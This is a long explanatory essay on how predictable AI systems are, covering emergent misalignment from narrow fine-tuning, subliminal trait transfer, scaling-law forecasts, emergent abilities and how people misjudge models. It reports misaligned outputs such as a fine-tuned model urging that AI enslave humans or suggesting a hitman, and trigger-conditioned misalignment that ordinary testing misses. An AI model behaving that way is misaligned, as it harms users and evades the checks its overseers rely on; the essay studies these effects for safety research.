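Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026; first released in February 2025) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security weakness. The users had not asked for weak code, and the answers contained no comment or explanation. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

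The fine-tuned model had also changed in ways unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

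Betley and colleagues trained several other models to narrow down the cause. One learned from secure code and did not become hostile. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. It did not become hostile either, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal, since someone who slips a weakness into a stranger's program probably means harm.

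Another model learned to comply with harmful requests but did not become hostile to users who asked harmless questions. The insecure-code model typically still refused harmful requests, so its training had done something other than remove its safeguards.

The researchers also produced the effect without code. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy on the lists without the instruction. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o gave almost none.

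The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between models. After training on insecure code, it was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but near zero for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. In their reply to *Nature*'s referees, published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues also report a follow-up study that trained models on subtly harmful advice. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on medical advice, 40% after legal advice and 51% after security advice. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, were 18%, 5% and 14%.

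Larger models in the same family usually show more of the effect, though Google's Gemma models are an exception. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that misalignment spread more widely from tasks a model had already learned well. In this case, growing capability widened the gap between what the trainers taught and what the model did.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

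Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. A 2026 Intelligibberish blog post, *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil*, reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment. The post gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence about how wrong the experts were.

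The referees disagreed about whether the result was surprising. One called the step from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another disagreed because earlier work had found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so a narrow dataset could easily switch off refusals everywhere. But the insecure-code model still refused harmful requests, and the model that had learned not to refuse them didn't become hostile, so the theory would have led to the wrong prediction. The referee also offered it after seeing the experiment, and finding a result unsurprising is much easier than predicting it.

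### Turning the surprise into a forecast

Several groups have traced emergent misalignment to "persona features", patterns of internal activity that a model first acquired from text about villains, sarcasm or deceit. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single persona features in well-behaved models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the features in misaligned models almost restored normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web pages for the origin of the features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

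*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account and offers a way to predict the effect. A model internally represents each question it reads as a long list of numbers. Using the model as it was before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues averaged these lists over the fine-tuning examples and measured how far each of 822 test questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, questions nearer the average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed and 0 would mean no relation.

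The method works better for kinds of question than for single answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The language model that judged the answers agreed only moderately with a human reader. Even so, an engineer could calculate the distances before training and learn where to look for problems, which nobody could have done in 2025.

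Other results support Li and colleagues' view that the effect depends closely on the data. When they rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the effect fell by about half on average. Earlier researchers had found nearly the same direction of internal activity in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, and hoped it was a general signature of misalignment. Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model worse. This doesn't refute Vetter and colleagues, since a feature that can cause hostile answers need not be the cause in every model. But it does mean a monitor built around one signature could miss other cases.

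The effect has replicated many times, though its size depends on details that have little to do with morals. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the single misalignment rate usually reported depends on the judge and the cut-off, and can fail to distinguish a model that has become hostile from one that has become less competent. Two models with the same rate may also misbehave in different ways, so the rate alone is not enough to predict which kind of harm to expect.

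### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which goes as follows:

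1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains something other than properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student learns from lists that came from a model without the instruction.
4. They ask both students to name their favourite animal.

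In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite far more often than the control does. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed this for several animals and also tried other preferences. In the most extreme case, a control student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the preference, since a simple classifier the researchers trained to tell the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

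Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and that its "number score" is 2*w* and its "owl score" is 3*w*. Training the teacher to favour owls moves *w* to 1.5, which raises the owl score from 3 to 4.5 and the number score from 2 to 3. A student that also starts at *w* = 1 and learns to match the teacher's number score must end at *w* = 1.5, so its owl score rises to 4.5 too, even though its training included nothing about owls. If the model used separate weights for numbers and owls, copying the number score would not change the owl score. Real networks have billions of weights, and the mathematical result covers only the direction in which the student moves, under suitable conditions.

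This fits the best-known limit on the effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that, in the original study, the trait did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different original models.

### When the transfer fails

Later experiments found further limits, some of which conflict. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student, trained with Qwen's standard instruction, named the wolf in 50% of its answers. Without that instruction it did so in 13%, not far above the original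 model's 9%.

Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't necessary, at least in small models. They also found that a shared starting point isn't necessary, although it helps a great deal. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a typical gain of less than one point. But one of those students gained 61 points, so a different starting point isn't a reliable safeguard.

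Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a trait transfers more easily between different models when the teacher writes ordinary text on many subjects instead of lists of numbers. Ordinary text can contain more clues to the trait that a filter misses, so this kind of transfer may be less mysterious.

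Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls acts like a fixed push on the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this push. Tang and colleagues tested a measure based on this idea and found that it no longer helped predict transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models but 5% to 36% in another.

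### Which surprises became predictable

A good test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict a new case. The explanation of CoinRun passes, since it implies that varying the coin's position should work, and it does. The explanation of emergent misalignment partly passes, because the distance measure identifies the questions most likely to draw harmful answers.

Subliminal learning has so far been harder to predict. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected the effect to weaken if the teacher could use only one-digit numbers, which leave less room for a hidden signal, but it grew stronger. They had just reproduced the effect themselves, so their mistake is more informative than the surprise of people who had never heard of it. In one set of teachers, Tang and colleagues found that training documents stating a preference in the first person gave the teacher a stronger preference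 than third-person documents did, but the teacher passed on less of it. Testing the teacher for a trait is therefore not enough to predict what its student will learn.

This field is still young, and researchers may yet learn to predict such behaviour. The rotation network shows how much one good explanation can achieve, although it is far easier to analyse than a large language model.

### From fine-tuning experiments to products

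These experiments show that an effect can happen, but not how often it happens in the systems people use. The sceptical referee pointed out that nobody would deliberately fine-tune a commercial model on insecure code alone. Mixing in good examples helps prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues replied that insecure code had to make up about 75% of the training set to cause it, although 25% was enough with bad medical advice. They also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

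A company would probably also notice a model that suggests hitmen when asked simple questions. Other versions of the experiment are more worrying because the misalignment was harder to notice. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies in the form of Python code. A company that tested such a model only with ordinary questions would have wrongly predicted that it was safe.

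Experiments on subliminal learning are artificial in a different way, because most of them give the teacher its trait by instruction. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which students picked up less of a trait when the teacher had acquired it through fine-tuning. But companies do train models on the output of other models. If a developer uses a model to write training data for its successor, and both start from the same weights, the conditions are close to those in which the effect is strongest. An unwanted trait might then pass to the successor through data that look clean, so checking the data would not replace testing the new model.

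## How well small models forecast larger ones

Developers can train a series of small models and extend the trend to predict how a planned larger model will perform. Comparing the prediction with the result is a fairly direct test of whether AI systems become less predictable as they grow more capable, because developers can make the prediction before they see the larger model.

### Average error

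A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

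A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limiting the number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limiting the amount of training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.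 For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by building a model of that size, called Chinchilla. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained with a similar amount of computing power, but on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, higher than for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

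Chinchilla's success also showed that an earlier scaling law was wrong. A 2020 study had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs instead of finished ones. Both laws correctly implied that larger training runs would reduce the loss, but the older one was wrong about how to divide the added computing power between model size and text.

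Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found two problems with the Chinchilla constants. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the points on a published graph and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit much worse. The original constants recommend about 70 tokens of text for each weight, although Chinchilla was trained on about 20. The new constants recommend about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods.

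Two formulas can agree closely on existing models and still give different forecasts for larger ones. For Chinchilla itself, the new constants give a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. For a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, they give 1.89 instead of 1.81. That original forecast of 1.81 is slightly below the new value of *E*, 1.82, which is the lowest loss the corrected formula allows for any model.

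The most famous successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted the formula *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c* to their results, where *L* is the loss, *C* is computing power and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. In an invented example, two successive tenfold increases in computing power reduce the loss from 2.6 to 1.8 and then to 1.4. The second reduction is half the first, and under the formula this halving continues, so four more tenfold increases should reduce the loss by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, to 1.025.

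OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on a collection of OpenAI's own code that GPT-4 had not trained on. OpenAI reports that it predicted this loss "with high accuracy", but it shows the match on a graph and does not state the size of the error. GPT-4 was far more capable than the models used to make the forecast, yet people could predict its average performance.

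Such a forecast depends on the large model using the same training method as the small ones. If a design search finds a better method, developers have to train new small models and fit the curve again. A hundred small runs, each using a ten-thousandth of the full run's compute, would add only 1% to the total. But if a system changed its training method faster than anyone could refit the curve, its forecasters' knowledge would be out of date.

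### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Most people care more about whether a model can add numbers or answer a medical question than about its loss, and the trend from smaller models can mislead them about such abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when the score jumped. In LaMDA, another family of models, the jump came at 68 billion.

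Results from smaller models misled experts about the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change in design, later did better than chance.

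The effect of a training technique can also reverse as models grow. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions worsened models with 8 billion weights or fewer but improved much larger ones. A developer who tried the technique only on small models would have rejected it. Another group soon made it work on smaller models of a different kind, so the size at which the technique starts to help is not fixed.

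Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from the way people score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model has the same chance of getting each token right, and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If the chances are independent, the model's chance of getting the point is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

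| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the test score rises more than fivefold. The model in the top row gets half of tokens right, yet it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such questions. Someone who saw only the test scores would think the model could not do the task at all.

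Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One was the all-or-nothing rule in the table, and the other gave a point if the option the model rated most probable in a multiple-choice question was correct.

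The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a company that wants software to transfer money to a ten-digit account number. A forecaster can predict accuracy per token and use it to calculate the chance of a completely correct answer. But a small error in the predicted accuracy produces a larger error in that chance. If accuracy per token turns out to be 0.93 instead of the expected 0.95, the chance of getting all ten digits right is 0.48, not 0.60.

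Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this did not let anyone predict at what size the scores would start to rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that smoother scoring removes only some of the jumps. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce two distinct groups of models, one good at the task and one bad. The average over many runs may then rise smoothly with size, but a developer who can afford only one large run can't be sure which group its model will fall into.

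### Why many tasks don't follow the loss

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because people must predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain this by following a single question through the scoring process. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the point because the right answer is the most likely option. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 but the wrong one 0.05, so it loses the point even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer.

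The study measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the computing power used to train a model correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The share fell to 40% when that probability was compared only with those of the listed alternatives, and it was lower still for plain accuracy. Schaeffer's earlier paper had proposed scoring the probabilities smoothly instead of awarding whole points, but this barely helped.

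Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often performance was close to a simple function of the loss. This held for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

The results also depended on details that might seem harmless to a forecaster. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of conversational questions. The collection that seemed to produce better models for a given loss changed when they measured the loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text. On a test of common sense, one research team's results rose and fell irregularly, while another team's followed a clean curve. The teams had trained on some of the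 same text, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The 39% is not an estimate of how many abilities are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues reused data from two earlier projects, which may share biases, and they point out that training neural networks was also unreliable until people learned how to do it. Some irregular tasks might follow a more complicated curve. One apparent failure came from a narrow range of models, and a wider range revealed the trend. But a developer can't assume a task will follow the curve without checking.

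Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks each miss by about 10 points, independently and in either direction, the forecast for the average will typically miss by about 1.5 points. But the average doesn't show whether the model can do a particular task, such as reading a prescription.

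*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) describes the record of forecasting performance on individual tasks as still mixed. Carefully chosen scores make irregularities less common but don't eliminate them. More encouragingly, the paper also reports that models with the same loss and the same original training text tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design and how they divide text into tokens.

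If a self-improving program searches for better network designs but keeps the training text fixed, people may be able to predict the new models' abilities from their loss. They would have less reason to trust that prediction if the program also chose or wrote the training text, as a model does when it produces data for its successor.

### Problems that no small model can solve

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the score itself. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

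But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Forecasters can extend a trend in success rates only if small models succeed at least occasionally, and very low rates are difficult or impossible to measure. The method therefore works for predicting improvements in abilities that small models already have to some degree, but not for predicting when a model will acquire an ability that they lack completely. Predicting when new abilities will appear would be more useful for safety, because an ability such as breaking into computers matters most when it first appears.

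OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier, smaller models, the larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Predicting success on a single question

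A user can't tell from a forecast for a whole benchmark whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to predict this, using 18 rubrics for rating how much ability and knowledge of various kinds a question requires. These include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same ratings. The language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

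Researchers can then describe an AI system by the level it reaches on each scale. Suppose a question demands level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in natural science. A system that reaches level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in science will probably fail, because its extra knowledge of science doesn't make up for its weaker reasoning. A second program, called an assessor, learns to predict success from the demand ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the assessor predicts well on questions it was not trained on, including questions from benchmarks left out of its training entirely.

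This gives the user of an AI system something like the passenger's map in the self-driving car example. It also suggests that an average score leaves out useful information, so poor predictions from benchmark scores don't prove that the systems themselves are erratic.

The assessor predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what it will contain. It also needs results from the system it assesses, so it can't make predictions for a model that hasn't been trained yet. People would have to measure the new version's levels again after each round of self-improvement. The ratings also depend on a language model correctly identifying what a question requires, which may become harder once the questions are difficult enough to challenge systems more capable than the rater.

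### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while its users may send billions a day. A harmful answer that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in the tests but will almost certainly appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from a small sample:

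1. They take a sample of requests, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer. A model that refuses every time they ask may still have a small chance of complying. For most experiments they calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to a particular harmful text, which avoids having to collect millions of answers.
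3. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fit a curve to them.
4. They extend the curve to estimate the highest probability among, say, 100,000 requests.

If we write the probability of a harmful answer as 10^(−*k*), the curve multiplies *k* by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Here *k* falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time. One request in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 should have at least 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017. Asking each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer, but somebody who found the worst of the 100,000 would need only about 60 tries on average to get one.

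Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and on versions of them from before the final stages of training, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

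A forecast of how often a model will fail can be off by a factor of ten and still be useful, though an error that large would be terrible in a forecast of GPT-4's loss. A company that expects a failure once in a thousand uses will act differently from one that expects it once in a billion.

The method predicts how a tested model will behave under more of the same kind of use, but not how a new model will behave. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. These assumptions fail when an agent is given new tools or a user invents a new trick. The method can therefore estimate how often a model will do something people already know to look for, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model will do in new situations.

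### Consistent errors and random ones

People can predict an error more easily if the model makes it every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether the errors of more capable systems are consistent in this way. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is also 9. An observer could soon predict the first model's answer exactly, but could only give the odds for the second model's answer.

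Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They asked models each question at least 30 times, using tests of general knowledge, science, programming and attitudes relevant to AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. For programming, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

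Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. When Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

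The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but variance fell more slowly. The networks seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

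Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a system improves in every respect. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from a quarter to two-thirds. The system makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to predict individually. This is a limited version of the claim that capability reduces predictability, and it applies more to specific outputs than to average performance.

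Averaging several answers reduces randomness. With o4-mini, averaging *n* answers divided the variance by about *n*, as statistical theory predicts. This works well for quiz questions but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Allowing models to reason for longer also made most of them slightly more consistent, perhaps because they used the extra reasoning to correct mistakes. Newer agents work on much longer tasks than those in this study, so random errors should accumulate, but the agents may also be better at noticing and correcting them.

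Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But all their tests had known right answers, and they believe the models' training had aimed at roughly those answers. They warn that if people train a model on the wrong objective, the error from that objective could dominate as the model's other errors disappear. A very capable system might then be quite predictable to anyone who knew what it had learned to pursue.

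Small models may give little warning that the same training will misalign a larger one. Training on insecure code, for example, hardly affected GPT-4o-mini but made GPT-4.1 badly misaligned, so a developer who had tried the data on the smaller model first would have expected the larger one to be fine.

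## How well people predict AI systems

A developer can train a series of small models and fit a curve before building a large one. Most people who use AI systems have much less evidence. A business owner deciding whether to let a language model answer clients' emails may have watched it do a few other jobs, and has to guess from those how it will handle the emails.

### From one answer to the next

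Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the "human generalization function". Once a person has seen a model answer one question, the function gives the person's belief that the model will get some other question right. To measure it, they ran an online survey in which each respondent did the following 15 times:

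1. Read a question and estimate how likely a large language model is to answer it correctly.
2. See how a model answered a different question.
3. Revise the estimate or leave it as it was.

When pairs of questions were chosen at random, people mostly kept their estimates the same. Few would expect a model's knowledge of a television sitcom to reveal much about its arithmetic. In later rounds of the survey, the researchers therefore favoured pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

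People's guesses followed a pattern that a program could learn. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey. Given one example in which people had changed their minds and one in which they hadn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the model in the survey had answered correctly was right 60% of the time. By BERT's estimates, people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

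Vafa and colleagues then used BERT in place of human respondents to check how well such expectations fitted eight real models. The score is high if people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a model with only 7 billion weights. The researchers also counted each wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, because some errors, such as bad medical advice, do far more harm than a missed chance to use the model. Under this weighting, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

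With that weighting, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. The two models differ by about one percentage point in a sample of 500 pairs of questions, which is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. The low scores for all eight models are more informative, because they mean that even on the questions a model was going to get wrong, people would on average have given it a better-than-even chance of being right.

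A more capable model can also do worse in use if people misjudge its limits. In an example from the same study, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Another user assumes the second model is good at mathematics in general, asks it 100 questions in each of the three subjects, and gets wrong answers to a third of them.

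Real models had gaps like this. The largest Llama 2 model worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one puzzle about a soccer match but not in another with almost the same wording.

The survey was a hard test of people's judgement, because respondents saw a single answer from a model they knew nothing about. Someone who uses the same model every day sees thousands of answers and may learn where it goes wrong. That knowledge becomes less reliable when the developer replaces the model.

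### Errors on easy questions

Odd gaps in ability would matter less if models failed only on questions that look difficult. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific project. They had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, answer questions about cities and science, and do office tasks such as changing the times in an agenda.

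In one study, participants judged how hard questions were, and the researchers converted their judgements into the percentage of people expected to fail. For unscrambling "ngiotuq", for example, this was about 50%. In another study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct.

People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to how the models would perform, since nearly all of them did worse on questions that people found harder. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest ones right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, though on science questions it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

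Zhou and colleagues use addition to show how this affects users. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for addition. Later models could often add 50-digit numbers, so people reasonably began to use them as calculators, but such a model might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The early models were worse at addition but easier to predict. This is the clearest case in either study of growing capability making a system less predictable to its users, and it happened as accuracy rose from very low to moderately high. A model that always added correctly would be easy to predict again.

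Older models also often gave responses that plainly weren't answers, while newer models trained to follow instructions usually gave plausible ones. In an invented example, an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and produces nonsense for the other 40. Its successor gets 65 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 5. The successor is more useful, but its user has to catch 30 plausible errors instead of 20.

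The participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could see were hard. They rarely did this only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check whether a word uses the right letters.

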